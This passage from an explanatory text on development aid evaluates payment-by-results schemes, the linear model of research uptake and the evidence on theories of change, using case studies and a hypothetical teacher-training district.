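The two clearest successes are weaker evidence than they look. The Ugandan evaluators compared two regions that may have differed in other ways. The Nepalese result measures the value of the whole programme, including its training, so it doesn't show what the payment method added. The scheme in Pakistan had met its logframe targets and passed a mid-term review, and DFID was surprised when the independent evaluation found so little.

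The World Bank's Health Results Innovation Trust Fund, which began in 2007, has supported some better comparisons. According to the Center for Global Development's *Health Results Innovation Trust Fund at 10*, seven of its quantitative evaluations were complete after a decade. On the whole, the schemes had improved at least some of the services they paid for. But clinics often received extra money, equipment or supervision along with the incentive, and any of these could have contributed to the improvement.

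The Zambian trial separated these effects. One group of clinics received equipment and performance pay, another received equipment and unconditional money, and the rest carried on as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of women who give birth in a clinic is 50% where nothing changes, 60% with unconditional money and 62% with performance pay. An evaluator who compares only the performance-pay clinics with the unchanged ones will credit performance pay with 12 percentage points, though its conditions added only 2. In the real trial, unconditional money also improved health, possibly at a lower cost per year of healthy life gained.

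Performance pay can also make things worse. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers randomly assigned 96 health areas to fixed funding or funding by results. Staff whose funding depended on results worked harder, but they did more of what they were already doing, and their clinics ended up with less revenue. Clist reports that health workers' take-home pay fell by an average of 34%, partly because of design problems. Their effort was real, so they were not gaming the measure, but they seem not to have known what else to try.

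### The freedom that rarely came

Supporters of payment by results can reply that most of these schemes did not leave the method to the recipient, which was the main idea. Clist largely agrees. The 2018 review distinguishes a "small" kind of payment by results, which adds a modest incentive to an ordinary project, from a "big" kind with a strong incentive, an excellent measure, a long contract and real freedom over methods. It found no clear example of the big kind among the eight schemes.

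Critics therefore cannot count Ethiopia or Rwanda as failures of the full idea, nor can supporters count Nepal as a success for it. Norway's agreement with Brazil, which Clist's review did not cover, came closest to the full idea because Brazil chose its own methods. But Brazil had cut deforestation sharply before the agreement and designed the fund partly to reward that reduction, so the agreement is poor evidence that the payments changed Brazil's behaviour.

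The Girls' Education Challenge, a £355 million British programme, shows why freedom was rare. Fifteen of its 37 projects had payments that depended on results. The charities running them still had to get changes to milestones and budgets approved, and some found this slow enough to discourage adaptation. They also became more cautious, because a charity that could lose a tenth of its funding, and might then have to dismiss staff, had good reason to stick to familiar methods. Innovation usually requires a few early failures, which these contracts penalised. Some organisations decided not to bid once they understood the terms.

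Clist thinks it naive to blame donors for not carrying out payment by results in its pure form, because they face the same constraints with every kind of aid. They find it hard to withhold money, commit for many years or give up control. The pure form has not had a fair trial, and the keenest user of payment by results produced no clear example of it in a decade. This is some evidence that the pure form is hard to carry out.

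### Conditions for paying by results

Supporters and sceptics agree on much of what the full version would need:

- The measure captures something the donor really cares about, and continues to do so once money depends on it.
- Somebody independent of the recipient checks the results.
- The recipient can influence the result and is free to change its methods.
- The payment is large enough to matter, and the contract lasts long enough for the recipient to try something, see the result and try again. Birdsall and Savedoff suggest at least five years.
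- The donor is really prepared to withhold the money.

Some of these conditions conflict. Paying the district's ministry for reading scores would leave it free to choose any method, but a drought could cost it the money however well the ministry did its work. Paying for trained teachers would remove most of that risk, but also most of that freedom. A recipient will also want compensation for risk. Clist points out that a 50% chance of $10 million is worth less than $5 million to a cautious organisation, so the donor has to offer more or accept fewer bidders. Dijkstra warns that a larger payment increases the temptation to game the measure.

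Independent checks cost money, though perhaps not too much. In Salud Mesoamérica, a health programme in Central America, monitoring and evaluation took about 12% of the budget, including surveys of clinics and households. At that rate, checking Gavi's $290 million would have cost about $35 million. That would have been well worth paying if Gavi overpaid by $140 million, as Lim and colleagues' figures imply, but on Gavi's own estimate the checks would have roughly broken even. In *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014), Kate McQueston and a co-author consider independent checks affordable, based on the World Bank's experience. Clist found that recipients and donors often thought the checks cost a lot and brought few other benefits.

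Dijkstra considers paying for results most promising where a donor wants private firms to supply poor households with tangible goods such as electricity or water. The firms would not otherwise share the donor's aim, and the chain from payment to benefit is short. In health and education, where a ministry or charity often shares the donor's aim and mainly lacks money, an ordinary grant may achieve as much without the risk and the cost of checking.

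Clist recommends that donors choose either the full version or a small one that is simple and cheap to check, because schemes in between have done worse than ordinary aid. The small version would suit the district better, since the donor is unlikely to promise payments for reading scores over many years. The donor could fund the course with an ordinary grant and add perhaps $50 for each teacher who passes an unannounced visit.

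## From research to policy: the linear model of uptake

Donors also fund research, and they often plan it as a results chain in which researchers produce findings, someone communicates them, officials adopt them, and people's lives improve. Critics call this the linear model of research uptake, where uptake means that people who make policy or run programmes use the findings.

Suppose a university tests coaching in the invented district and finds that it raises the share of trained teachers who use the new methods from 20% to 50%. Under a linear plan, the researchers publish a report in January 2029 and send the education ministry a summary in March. The ministry then pays for coaches across the country, and more children learn to read.

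### What the linear model assumes

The Research and Policy in Development programme (RAPID), which began in 2002 at the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, studied why research so often fails to influence policy. *Bridging Research and Policy* (Young, 2005) describes three assumptions behind the linear model that researchers had come to doubt.

The linear model assumes that influence runs only from research to policy. In the district, the ministry may have suggested the trial because it could no longer afford the course, in which case policy shaped the research first.

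Another is that researchers and policymakers form two separate communities. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), an American review, finds some crude truth in this. Researchers want a reliable account of the world and talk in probabilities, while officials want a workable answer and prefer certainty. But the ministry's statisticians may have helped run the trial, and some of the researchers may once have worked for the ministry.

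The linear model's last assumption is that research yields a fixed set of findings to hand over. But officials combine a finding with their own experience and what teachers tell them. The finding also changes as people summarize it, so that "coaching helped in one district with experienced trainers" becomes "coaching works".

These doubts predate RAPID. In the 1960s the US government asked Carol Weiss to evaluate an anti-poverty programme. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back. She went on to study how governments use research, and in a 1979 paper she set out the conditions under which a study commissioned by officials can settle a decision. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, quotes about eight. Somebody must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The decision must depend partly on information, and someone must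 have worked out which information. The research must fit the circumstances, reach clear and well-supported conclusions, and arrive before the decision is made. The decision-makers must understand it, and it must not offend strong political interests. If each of eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold only about 17% of the time.

### Kinds of use

Weiss thought researchers were disappointed partly because they looked for only one kind of use. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace the terms "instrumental" and "conceptual" to Robert Rich and "symbolic" to Karin Knorr, both writing in 1977, though later writers often credit Weiss with the standard list of uses. Weiss called conceptual use "enlightenment". In her own later list, she replaced symbolic use with the similar "tactical" use and added "imposed" use.

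| Kind of use | What happens | Example in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | People apply a finding directly to a decision | The ministry reads the trial and hires coaches |
| Conceptual | Research changes how people think about a problem | Officials stop asking how many teachers attended a course and start asking what happens in class |
| Symbolic | People cite research to defend a decision they made for other reasons, or commission it to put off acting | A minister who has already promised coaches to the teachers' union quotes the trial in a speech |
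| Imposed | A rule obliges people to use research | A donor pays only for methods that have passed a trial |

The boundaries between types of research use are blurred. Donald Pelz pointed out in 1978 that the same evidence is used conceptually when it reassures an official about a choice already made, and symbolically when the official shows it to a legislative committee. People can also use research without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum unaware that research supports it.

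The linear model describes instrumental use. Weiss believed that research more often works conceptually, as ideas slowly spread among officials and the public. This influence is real but very hard to trace, because an official who has absorbed an idea over ten years may not remember where it came from.

Conceptual influence can also do harm. Weiss warned that simplified or wrong ideas spread in the same way as sound ones, and called the result "endarkenment". *Bridging Research and Policy* (Court and Young, 2003), an earlier RAPID study with the same main title, describes an example from Kerala, India. Policymakers there accepted incomplete research on irrigation because it supported the mistaken view they already held.

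### Context, evidence and links

RAPID's alternative to the linear model groups the factors that affect uptake under three headings. Context covers politics and institutions, including who would lose from a change. Evidence covers whether the research is credible, offers a practical solution and comes in a form officials can follow. Links are the networks and trust between researchers, officials and go-betweens such as journalists and campaigners. External influences, chiefly donors and international politics, fall outside all three.

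Young concludes that research is more likely to affect policy if it fits what policymakers can accept, or if someone puts enough pressure on them to change what they can accept. The research also has to be convincing and useful, and researchers and policymakers need to know and trust each other, but these conditions are rarely all met at once.

In 1999, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund began asking poor countries that wanted debt relief or cheap loans to write Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers. A 2004 briefing from ODI explains how the idea caught on. The Asian financial crisis and years of failed reforms in Africa had left both institutions under attack, and campaigners were demanding faster debt relief. Officials had commissioned their own studies, which were written in language they understood, and could point to Uganda, which already had a similar plan. The people involved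 also knew one another well, and one of them said that no player was "more than two handshakes away" from any other.

The policy then created a demand for more research. Governments needed poverty data to write their papers. *Making the Most of Research* (Carden, 2005), a study of projects funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), reports that Senegal's government asked a research team to play a central part in writing its paper. A diagram with arrows running only from research to policy would leave out this effect of policy on research.

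### Twenty years of evidence in Kenya

In the case that RAPID studied most closely, by contrast, about 20 years of evidence had not changed the law. Kenya's Veterinary Surgeons Act, copied almost unchanged from Britain, allowed only vets to treat other people's animals. In the early 1980s, budget cuts nearly ended the government's veterinary service. Charities then began training villagers as "paravets" who could treat common illnesses, and the idea spread fast across the dry north. The Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG), one of these charities, collected evidence that the paravets were useful, but their work was still illegal in 2005.

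According to Young, politics mattered most. Donors were encouraging government vets to set up private practices, and the vets came to see paravets as a threat to their income. ITDG also aimed its workshops and publications at people who ran similar projects, so senior officials saw little of the evidence. The movement found its main ally in government by accident, when Dr Kajume, a provincial veterinary officer, went to a workshop with orders to close it down. Livestock keepers and field staff there convinced him that the paravets were worth having, and he persuaded his director to let the projects continue.

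In January 1998 the Kenya Veterinary Board published a letter in the national press that threatened legal action against anyone involved. Forced to act, the government brought vets, charities and officials together and commissioned a study from a team that all sides trusted. Everyone agreed on a draft law, but the leaders of Kenya's veterinary bodies change every year, and the new leaders blocked the draft.

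A funder who counted new laws would record this as a failure. Yet farmers in the north had been getting help with sick animals for years, so the benefit did not depend on government uptake. The law still mattered, because it left the paravets open to prosecution and kept their work out of official plans.

### Success in two Tanzanian districts

In rural Tanzania, researchers surveyed households to find out which diseases people had, and health officials in two districts used the results to reform their services. The project fitted the plans of the government, which already wanted local health workers to make more decisions. Carden reports that efforts to spread the method slowed after the pilot because health organisations did not coordinate and the central ministry had no settled place for the new tools.

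Infant mortality in the two districts fell by 28% in two years according to Court and Young, and by over 40% between 2000 and 2003 according to Young. Both say only that the reforms "contributed" to the fall. These figures include any fall that would have happened without the surveys, so the surveys' effect could be much smaller.

### Working together from the start

Interactive models replace the handover of findings with continuing contact. Researchers and users together choose the question, discuss results as they emerge and decide what to do about them. In *Identifying the Qualities of Research–Policy Partnerships in International Development*, Georgalakis and Rose call this "sustained interactivity", a term they take from Michael Huberman. They say a good partnership also has "bounded mutuality", meaning that the partners share some aims within the limits of their separate jobs, and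 "policy adaptability", the ability to adjust the work and its presentation when an opportunity arises.

In the district, the university might start by asking the ministry's budget staff what is the most the ministry could pay for coaching. Testing a scheme that costs twice that much would be a waste, even if the results were good.

All this contact takes time, and officials often change jobs. A research team's partners may be mid-level staff with little influence over their ministers. They may also filter out awkward findings, and a researcher who depends on their goodwill has a reason to let them. In Kenya, the joint study of the paravets had nearly everything an interactive model recommends, but one change of leadership among the vets undid it.

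Contact between researchers and policymakers is therefore one more link to test. Guillot Wright and Oliver, in *Improving the Influence of Evidence*, describe an American scheme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, that identifies legislators' priorities, recruits and trains researchers who work on them, and helps the two groups keep working together. The scheme is based on the assumption that a shared interest, such as preventing child abuse, will lead to more use of evidence in legislation. This is a results chain with a doubtful middle step, but the step is at least stated explicitly.

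### What cases chosen afterwards can show

Much of this advice comes from cases that people picked after they knew the outcome. IDRC's staff suggested Carden's 22 cases because they believed the research had influenced policy. Court and Young invited proposals, received about 200 and accepted 50. Researchers wrote almost all of the 50, often about their own work, and only about a fifth of the 50 described research that had no impact. Young himself had spent ten years with ITDG in Kenya, and he wrote the fuller study of the paravets with Kajume.

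Studying only successful research programmes can make an irrelevant factor look important. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 programmes influence a policy, and 80% of all the programmes have close contact with officials, which makes no difference to their chances. Someone who studies only the 100 successes will find close contact in 80 of them and may well recommend it to everybody. But it was just as common among the unsuccessful programmes, 720 of 900.

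Carden wanted to understand how influence happens, not how often, and Court and Young warn against drawing definitive conclusions from their cases. A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim, and the Kenyan case is enough to show that good evidence does not guarantee a change in the law. The Tanzanian case suggests what to look for when a pilot fails to spread. The cases are much weaker support for Court and Young's finding that context matters most, because almost any failure can look like the fault of politics in hindsight, especially to researchers whose work officials ignored.

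### Where the line holds

Shaxson (2010) defends the linear model for some purposes in *Improving the impact of development research through better research communications and uptake*, a background paper for a workshop of aid donors. In her example, researchers report the result of a clinical trial and send a summary to doctors and health officials. The officials then change the policy or treatment guideline, and doctors change what they prescribe. Shaxson thinks the model works best when a finding holds in many settings or meets a specific need, the issue is fairly simple, the change is cheap and low-risk, and strong institutions have reasons to act.

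RAPID's objections are much weaker for clinical treatment. As with iodine, a drug's effect usually depends little on the setting, so a finding from one place tends to hold in others. Organisations such as the Cochrane Collaboration exist to review trials, so someone is ready to use the results. A doctor can often choose a treatment without first building a coalition. The National Research Council lists the choice of clinical treatment among the rare cases in which people apply research directly to a decision.

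Even in medicine, the last step can fail. Young notes that some governments were reluctant to act against HIV despite clear evidence of what caused AIDS and how to prevent its spread. Kenya's vets were likewise arguing less about how to treat sick goats than about who could charge for the treatment. A trial can settle whether a treatment works, but it has much less influence over who provides or pays for it.

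Social policy sometimes fits the linear model too. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor families who met certain conditions, and rigorous evaluations of it helped win more funding in Mexico and for similar programmes in Latin America, Asia and Africa. Jones, Datta and Jones (2009) cite this success in *Knowledge, policy and power* but say such cases are not the norm.

### Second thoughts at RAPID, and a use for linear plans

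Jones and her colleagues, writing for RAPID itself, concluded that no single framework can capture how knowledge and policy interact. They still thought RAPID's framework was a useful place to start, but they wanted more attention to power, to differences between sectors such as trade and education, and to knowledge from outside formal research, including what citizens know from experience.

Another weakness is that the framework lists factors without weighing them. Suppose the district's researchers have excellent evidence and good links, but the minister is hostile. They can use the framework to identify the minister as a problem, but not to decide whether to wait, campaign or give up. They could also explain any outcome afterwards under one of the three headings.

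Mendizabal, Datta and Young reported in a candid 2011 review of RAPID's training work that many of the organisations it worked with had wanted short workshops and "how to" tools, and that RAPID had mostly supplied them. Little published work had assessed the results, and their review looked mainly at how RAPID worked, not at its impact. RAPID therefore had rather little evidence about its own effects, although it urged others to use evidence. By then it was teaching people to start by deciding whom they wanted to influence and what those people should do differently, but it still included a flexible logframe among its suggested tools.

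This makes more sense than it first appears to, because someone has to decide how much to spend on communication, and when. Shaxson cites a review of two DFID research portfolios, which found that more than 30% of the budget went on uptake. Basic research programmes spent only about 5%, while some practical ones spent up to 75%. Knowing that policy is complex doesn't help a manager choose a figure in that range, but a list of steps at least lets them estimate the cost of a summary, a meeting with officials and a visit to a pilot site. Court and Young also found that uptake was greatest where a programme had a clear communication strategy from the start, though their evidence comes from the same self-selected cases.

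A linear plan can be useful for budgeting even if it does not predict how research will influence policy. If the district's researchers have $100,000 for communication, they might commit $60,000 to the report and regular meetings with the ministry. They could keep the other $40,000 for an opportunity whose timing nobody can predict, such as a new minister or a scandal over exam results.

### Impact targets for researchers

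Problems start when a funder turns the plan into a target. Georgalakis and Rose report that aid donors increasingly want to attribute policy changes to particular studies, as proof of academic quality and value for money. This extends the results agenda to research, along with several of its faults.

If ten studies contribute to one new law, each team can truthfully report that it influenced a law, and a funder that adds up the reports will count ten laws.

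A target also rewards researchers for working where officials already want the answer. In Peru, an IDRC project found that mining at high altitude harmed the health of miners and their families. The health ministry, like most Peruvians, believed that people adapt to the altitude. Budget cuts then closed the government institute that might have taken up the findings. A team that had to influence two policies by 2005 would have done better to work in Senegal, where the government had asked for help, even though Peru's officials arguably had more to learn.

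Influence also does not show that the research was right. The irrigation study in Kerala would have met a target for uptake. Carden writes that influence on policy is only a means to better lives, and warns that researchers who forget this will start to design their work around influence.

Georgalakis (2017), in *Is it time to stop talking about research uptake?*, adds that results frameworks can displace reflection and learning, and suggests dropping the phrase "research uptake" because it puts all the emphasis on supplying knowledge and then using it. These arguments are mostly about incentives and backed by experience, which is weaker evidence than the survey data that exposed false vaccination reports. Georgalakis also warns that ministers who hear only that everything is very complex may stop paying for the research.

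Funders could instead divide responsibility much as the logframe's inventors did between outputs and purpose. Young observes that researchers can control how credible their evidence is and how well they communicate it, but not much of the politics. The district's donor could hold the university responsible for running a sound trial and getting a clear summary to the ministry before the ministry sets its budget. Someone else could ask two years later what the ministry did with the findings, and the university would have no reason to exaggerate the answer.

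## Did theories of change do better?

Carol Weiss helped develop the theory of change, the best-known remedy for the logframe's faults. In 1995 she described it as "a theory of how and why an initiative works". American evaluators of community programmes were the first to use the idea, and aid agencies adopted it later. Valters reports in *Theories of Change in International Development* (2014) that most donors by then required a theory of change.

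Supporters of theories of change hoped that having to explain why a plan should work would make people think harder about it, and that their projects would then do more good. There is some evidence that people do think harder, but almost none that their projects do more good as a result.

### The teacher-training project, redrawn

Planners often build a theory of change backwards, according to *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016). They start with the long-term change and ask what would have to happen just before it, then before that, until they reach something the project can do.

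Planners in the invented district would start from the goal of children reading better. To reach it, children need good lessons, reading material, and time in school. The group that wrote the logframe chose lessons and moved the other two to the assumptions column. A theory of change would keep all three in the diagram, with a reason for each link and the names of other people who affect it. Part of the diagram might look like this.

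| Link | Why it should hold | What must be true | Who else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers take the course, then try the new lesson | They have practised it in front of colleagues and expect it to work | Head teachers allow the lesson; classes have books | Head teachers, school inspectors |
| Teachers try the lesson, then keep using it | They see pupils respond, and get help when a lesson goes badly | Pupils respond within a few weeks; somebody is there to help | Colleagues, coaches |
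| Teachers keep using it, then children read better | Each child reads aloud more often and learns of mistakes sooner | Pupils come to school and understand the language of the lessons | Parents, the ministry |
| Children read better, then come to school more often | Children who can follow a lesson are keener to attend | Families do not need them for work | Parents, local employers |

The last row is a loop, because better attendance should raise reading scores further. The diagram could also show other routes to the goal. Teachers who meet on the course may start lending each other books, and the ministry could print the five lesson steps in the teachers' handbook.

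The reasons are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose classroom visits find that only 20% of trained teachers use the new methods. In the logframe this is just a missed target. Planners who have separated trying the lesson from keeping it up would also ask teachers whether they ever tried it. If 80% did, most of them gave up, so the second link is weak and coaches may help. If only 25% did, most of them kept it up. The trouble then comes earlier, perhaps from head teachers who won't allow the lesson, and money for coaches would probably be wasted.

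A careful planner could get much of this from the expanded logframes that date from the 1970s. Many of the people Vogel (2012) spoke to for *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* saw the new interest in theories of change as an attempt to recover the analysis that was always supposed to come before the logframe table. But the layout probably matters too. A manager in Nepal told Valters that logframes label outside factors as assumptions "as if they don't matter", while a theory of change makes them part of the story.

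A theory of change can still omit important things. If nobody asks what teachers will cut to make time for reading, the diagram will leave out arithmetic, as the logframe did. It also doesn't show how much each route contributes, so planners can't use it to judge whether the handbook would be better value than the course. A diagram with enough arrows to be realistic may be clear only to the people who drew it. Duncan Green of Oxfam has suggested that teams who find such diagrams useful should perhaps throw them away afterwards.

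### A tool, a way of thinking and a phrase

Valters (2015), in *Theories of Change*, distinguishes three meanings of "theory of change". It can be a tool, usually a document or diagram that expands on the logframe's assumptions column. It can be an approach, meaning a habit of questioning how change happens and adjusting the work accordingly. It has also become a fashionable phrase, as when people in meetings ask "What is your theory of change for that?" to find out why a plan should work.

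An organisation can have any one of these without the others. The district's ministry could commission a good diagram and never use it. A trainer who has never heard the term "theory of change" might notice that teachers stop using the lesson after a month, then work out why and change the course.

The confusion shows up in the guidance that agencies give their staff. For *Understanding 'Theory of Change' in International Development*, Stein and Valters (2012) collected 246 documents and reviewed the 48 that contained substantial guidance or discussion. They found no agreed definition of the term. Writers recommended theories of change for planning, monitoring and evaluation, describing a programme to others, and learning. They also used "assumption" and "evidence" inconsistently. Stein and Valters warned that without clearer terms the idea could become another development "fuzzword". Their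 review covers what guides recommend, which may be quite different from what people do.

Vogel interviewed 40 people at 25 organisations, including nine donor agencies and seven international charities. DFID, which had worked formally with theories of change since 2010, commissioned the study because it wanted a more consistent approach. Interviewees agreed that a theory of change should at least cover the context, the long-term change and who benefits from it, the expected sequence of events, and the assumptions, and should include a diagram and a short written summary. They also felt strongly that donors should not make theories of change compulsory, because they would then quickly become a compliance exercise.

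Vogel found these organisations through an email survey, recommendations and volunteers, so people who liked the method were probably more likely to take part. Their warning is more striking because they had reason to want the method to spread. Britain did not follow the advice, and its current rules still require theories of change.

### Freedom to explain, and stories for donors

The most detailed study of what happens inside an organisation is Valters's 2014 account of the Asia Foundation, a development charity based in San Francisco. Researchers from the London School of Economics studied its work on community mediation in Nepal and Sri Lanka, conflict in the Philippines, and local government and policing in Timor-Leste, generally spending about three months in each country. Valters also spent six months with the Foundation in Sri Lanka, and interviewed staff in all four countries as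 well as officials at DFID, which funded the programmes and the research.

Many staff welcomed the chance to write down ideas they had worked with for years but never stated. Silas Everett, who ran the Cambodian office, described a group of young people who wanted money for an online campaign against illegal logging. He would have had doubts anyway, but said that using theories of change had led to "deeper questions". A programme director in the Philippines office sometimes went through three versions of a theory in one day. The office also regularly asked colleagues and outsiders to challenge its theories.

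But staff also used these documents to win and keep funding. A few people in each office usually wrote them, with little involvement from governments, partners or the people the programmes served. In Sri Lanka, the Foundation claimed that mediation would improve access to justice, social harmony and relations between citizens and the state. There was little evidence for the last two claims, and the Foundation had developed them independently of the Sri Lankan government, which ran the mediation service. Improving relations between citizens and the state was one of DFID's priorities. In Nepal, claims without strong evidence spread from the documents to the country office's staff and even to local mediators.

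The teacher-training project could go wrong in the same way. If the donor's current priority were trust in government, the planners might add a claim that parents who see better lessons will trust the state more. Trainers would repeat this to teachers, and in a few years everyone might believe it without anyone having asked parents whether it was true.

Ambitious claims had other causes besides donors. In Nepal the list of expected benefits grew partly because project sites had reported unforeseen changes. In Timor-Leste an academic adviser deliberately wrote an abstract, long-term vision, and staff knew that the changes it described would take much longer than their funding cycle. A vague theory can also help a sensitive programme continue, since a government that would reject a plan to reform its police may tolerate "better relations" with them. But evaluators can't easily test a theory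 that is vague enough for everyone to accept.

Valters concluded that using theories of change to account for money can have "a corrosive effect on their honesty and usefulness". The Philippine office's experience gives this some support. Its staff found the process useful, partly, they said, because "we never have to publish it", while some other offices revisited their theories mainly because DFID wanted them submitted. But the Philippine office's staff were also unusually keen, and Valters found that personalities made a large difference everywhere. Four offices are too few to separate the effect of privacy from the effect of enthusiasm.

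Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, recommended the study because Valters had been able to watch theories of change in use. Green had earlier asked whether they would end up like the logframe. One DFID adviser seemed to think they already had, and told Valters they had become "another corporate stick to beat people with".

### A compass for advocates

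Advocacy is a hard test for any plan, because opportunities appear without warning and depend on other people. In *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change*, Ho, van Wessel and Tamas (2020) studied an advocacy programme that the Dutch development organisation Hivos ran with partners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They read the programme's documents and interviewed 13 advocates and managers.

Hivos's global office led the writing of a general theory of change, and partners in each country adapted it. Its main benefit was coordination. In one country, for example, five partners each took responsibility for one or two of the routes in the diagram. Some partners, however, found the general version incomprehensible or unworkable and struggled to adapt it. People at every level said a good theory of change should be simple, although much of the literature praises detailed ones. A simple version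 left partners more room to add what they knew.

When an opportunity came up, the advocates checked their theory of change for strong reasons not to take it. They did not use the theory to decide what to do each day. Ho and colleagues compare this approach to using a compass and a large-scale map. Valters had recommended the same approach in 2015, with the slogan "compass, not map".

The advocates said that their success depended on personal contacts, experience they found hard to describe, and enthusiasm for a particular cause. None of these appeared in the formal theories, and contacts were left out on purpose because "nobody wants to share their networks". In the district, an adviser might persuade the ministry to keep the daily reading lesson because the adviser and the minister's deputy went to school together. That connection could be the most important link in the project, but a sensible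 adviser would not include it in a document for the donor.

Advocates did learn and adapt, mostly by talking to trusted colleagues, but they rarely went back to the written assumptions. This makes it hard to judge learning from the documents, because a team may adapt every week without revising its written theory.

A later article, *Theory of Change in Multi-country Advocacy Programmes* (van Wessel, Ho and Tamas, 2025), reached much the same conclusions about how theories of change are used within countries. It found that they gave local organisations guidance and helped them coordinate, but had limited relevance to strategy and left out the local strengths on which results depended. They could help or hinder local control of the work, depending on how people used them. The article comes from the same team and covers the same kind of programme, so it adds little independent support. The findings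 may also apply less to a teacher-training project, where next month's work is easier to predict.

### Keeping both documents

Many donors want a logframe as well as a theory of change, so some writers have tried to make the two work together. Ringhofer and Kohlweg (2019), in *Has the Theory of Change established itself as the better alternative*, argue that the logframe has become mainly a way for donors to manage performance, and that theories of change have restored some of the analysis that was lost. They recommend using both, provided that people use them flexibly and as aids to learning. This is their judgment as consultants, and they did not measure what happens when agencies follow the advice.

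But donors often tie funding to the logframe. If the district's theory of change suggests coaching while its logframe still requires 1,000 trained teachers, the manager will probably train the teachers. Valters suggests restricting the logframe to inputs and outputs that the project can realistically deliver at first, and revising it often. A DFID programme in Nigeria had at least a dozen working versions of its logframe, so a logframe need not be rigid if the donor allows changes.

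The Asia Foundation tried scheduled revision under a partnership with the Australian government that began in 2012. Staff in several countries met regularly to review recent events, decisions, successes and obstacles, and then reconsidered their theories of change. Valters also proposes holding programmes accountable for how much they have learned and how they have adapted. Bakewell and Garbutt proposed something similar in 2005. Both proposals carry the risk that organisations will improve their writing about learning more than they improve their learning.

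### What reviewers found in health programmes

A review of public health papers by Breuer and colleagues gives some idea of how often people follow the method's own rules. They found 62 papers that used the phrase "theory of change", the latest from 2013. Of these, 49 reported using a theory of change in an evaluation, but only 18 reported using one to develop the programme. Just two explicitly described using one to choose indicators for monitoring a programme while it was running.

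Of the 44 papers that set out a theory, 40 stated the long-term change, but only seven (16%) stated any assumptions, even though making assumptions explicit is supposed to be the main improvement over the logframe. Only three of the 62 papers identified unexpected consequences of a programme, so theories of change do not seem to have fixed tunnel vision either.

One of the better examples concerned the supply of medicines to community health workers in Ethiopia, Malawi and Rwanda. The researchers used a theory of change to work out where supplies were getting stuck and to choose steps that might free them. They later used it to compare which of the necessary conditions held in each country, and explained the differences by factors such as travel times and the kinds of medicine that health workers carried.

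A newer review, *Improving child health service interventions through a Theory of Change* (Jones, Paterson and colleagues, 2023), found slightly more attention to assumptions. It examined 38 studies, nearly all published after the earlier review. Ten stated assumptions, and ten discussed refining the theory over time. Only two reported that the intended beneficiaries or their communities helped to develop the theory. In nine, the theory appeared to have been developed after the programme. Such a theory may help an evaluator, but, like a logframe filled in at the last minute, it cannot have improved the programme's design.

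A third review, *Integration of evidence into Theory of Change frameworks in the healthcare sector* (Romão, Setti and colleagues, 2023), examined 18 studies and guides. The World Health Organization commissioned it because it wanted people to use evidence more explicitly when developing these theories. The usual sources of evidence were an organisation's own data, published research and consultation. Their authors seldom explained why they had chosen one source over another, and only four of the 18 documents described revising a theory. Breuer and colleagues' review is one of the 18, so the two reviews' findings overlap.

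All these figures describe what authors chose to publish. A team may spend a week arguing about its assumptions and then leave them out of a short journal article, so the true shares could be higher, at least among teams that publish. But people who write a paper about a theory of change have probably taken it more seriously than people who submit one because a donor requires it.

For the book *Theories of Change in Reality*, Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell (2024) asked nearly 30 evaluators and programme theorists for short essays on the method's strengths and limits. The contributors include people who have worked with it for decades, and some are fairly blunt. Mary Tangelder's essay is titled "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change", and Bob Williams asks why evaluators write theories of change for programmes but not for their own evaluations. Essays like these can show how the method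 goes wrong, but not how often, or whether programmes that use it get better results.

### Better documents, decisions and results

Some supporters have made strong claims about results. De Silva, Breuer and colleagues (2014) argue in *Theory of Change* that complex health programmes need a theory-based design process if they are to be "more likely to be effective, sustainable and scalable". To test this, researchers would have to check three outcomes in turn: whether a theory of change produces a better document, with clearer reasons and assumptions; whether the document, or the discussion behind it, changes a decision; and whether the changed decision leads to better results for people.

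| Study | Documents | Decisions | Results for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel | Users' opinions | Users' opinions | No data |
| Valters, on the Asia Foundation | Close study in four countries | Staff's own accounts | No comparison |
| Ho and colleagues | Close study of one programme | Advocates' own accounts | No comparison |
| Breuer and colleagues | Counts of what papers included | Counts of papers that described use in design or monitoring | No comparison |
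| Jones and colleagues | Counts of what papers included | Authors' comments on the method's value | No comparison |
| Romão and colleagues | Counts of steps and sources of evidence | No data | No data |

None of these studies compared programmes that had a theory of change with similar programmes that did not. There is also little evidence on whether theories of change affected decisions. Tom Parks, a former regional director at the Asia Foundation, said that the theory of change process was a great way to discredit bad theories and that "we've seen it happen". If so, it may have saved money and prevented harm. But Valters doesn't report what the Foundation stopped doing as a result, or whether Everett's deeper questions changed the decision about the logging campaign.

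Breuer and colleagues found no study that used a theory of change alongside a randomised trial. All four, including De Silva, had helped to make the case for the method in 2014, so they had little reason to play down its record. Such trials would be useful, but they would test the project rather than the planning method. A trial of the teacher-training project would compare districts with and without the course, so it could show that the course works, but not that the planners' diagram had made it work better.

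A successful trial would not prove the diagram right. Cieslik and Leeuwis, in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, point out that a programme can work in a way its theory doesn't describe. If the course raised reading scores only because teachers lent each other books, the trial would still succeed. To find out how the course worked, the evaluators would have to measure the steps between the course and the scores, including some not in the plan.

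### A trial that could answer the question

Comparing existing programmes would have the same weakness as the surveys of logframe users, because well-run organisations are probably more likely to write good theories of change. A fair test would require choosing at random who uses the method.

Suppose a country gives each of its 200 district education offices a grant to improve reading, and each office writes its own plan. Researchers toss two coins for every office. The first decides whether the office plans with a logframe alone or with a theory of change as well. All offices get the same number of planning days and equally skilled help, since otherwise any benefit might come from the extra time to think. The second coin decides whether the office reviews its plan every six months, with permission to change it. This makes four groups of about 50 offices. Reviews are included because Vogel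 and Valters both attribute much of the benefit of theories of change to continued discussion, and a regularly reviewed logframe might work just as well.

The researchers would measure all three outcomes:
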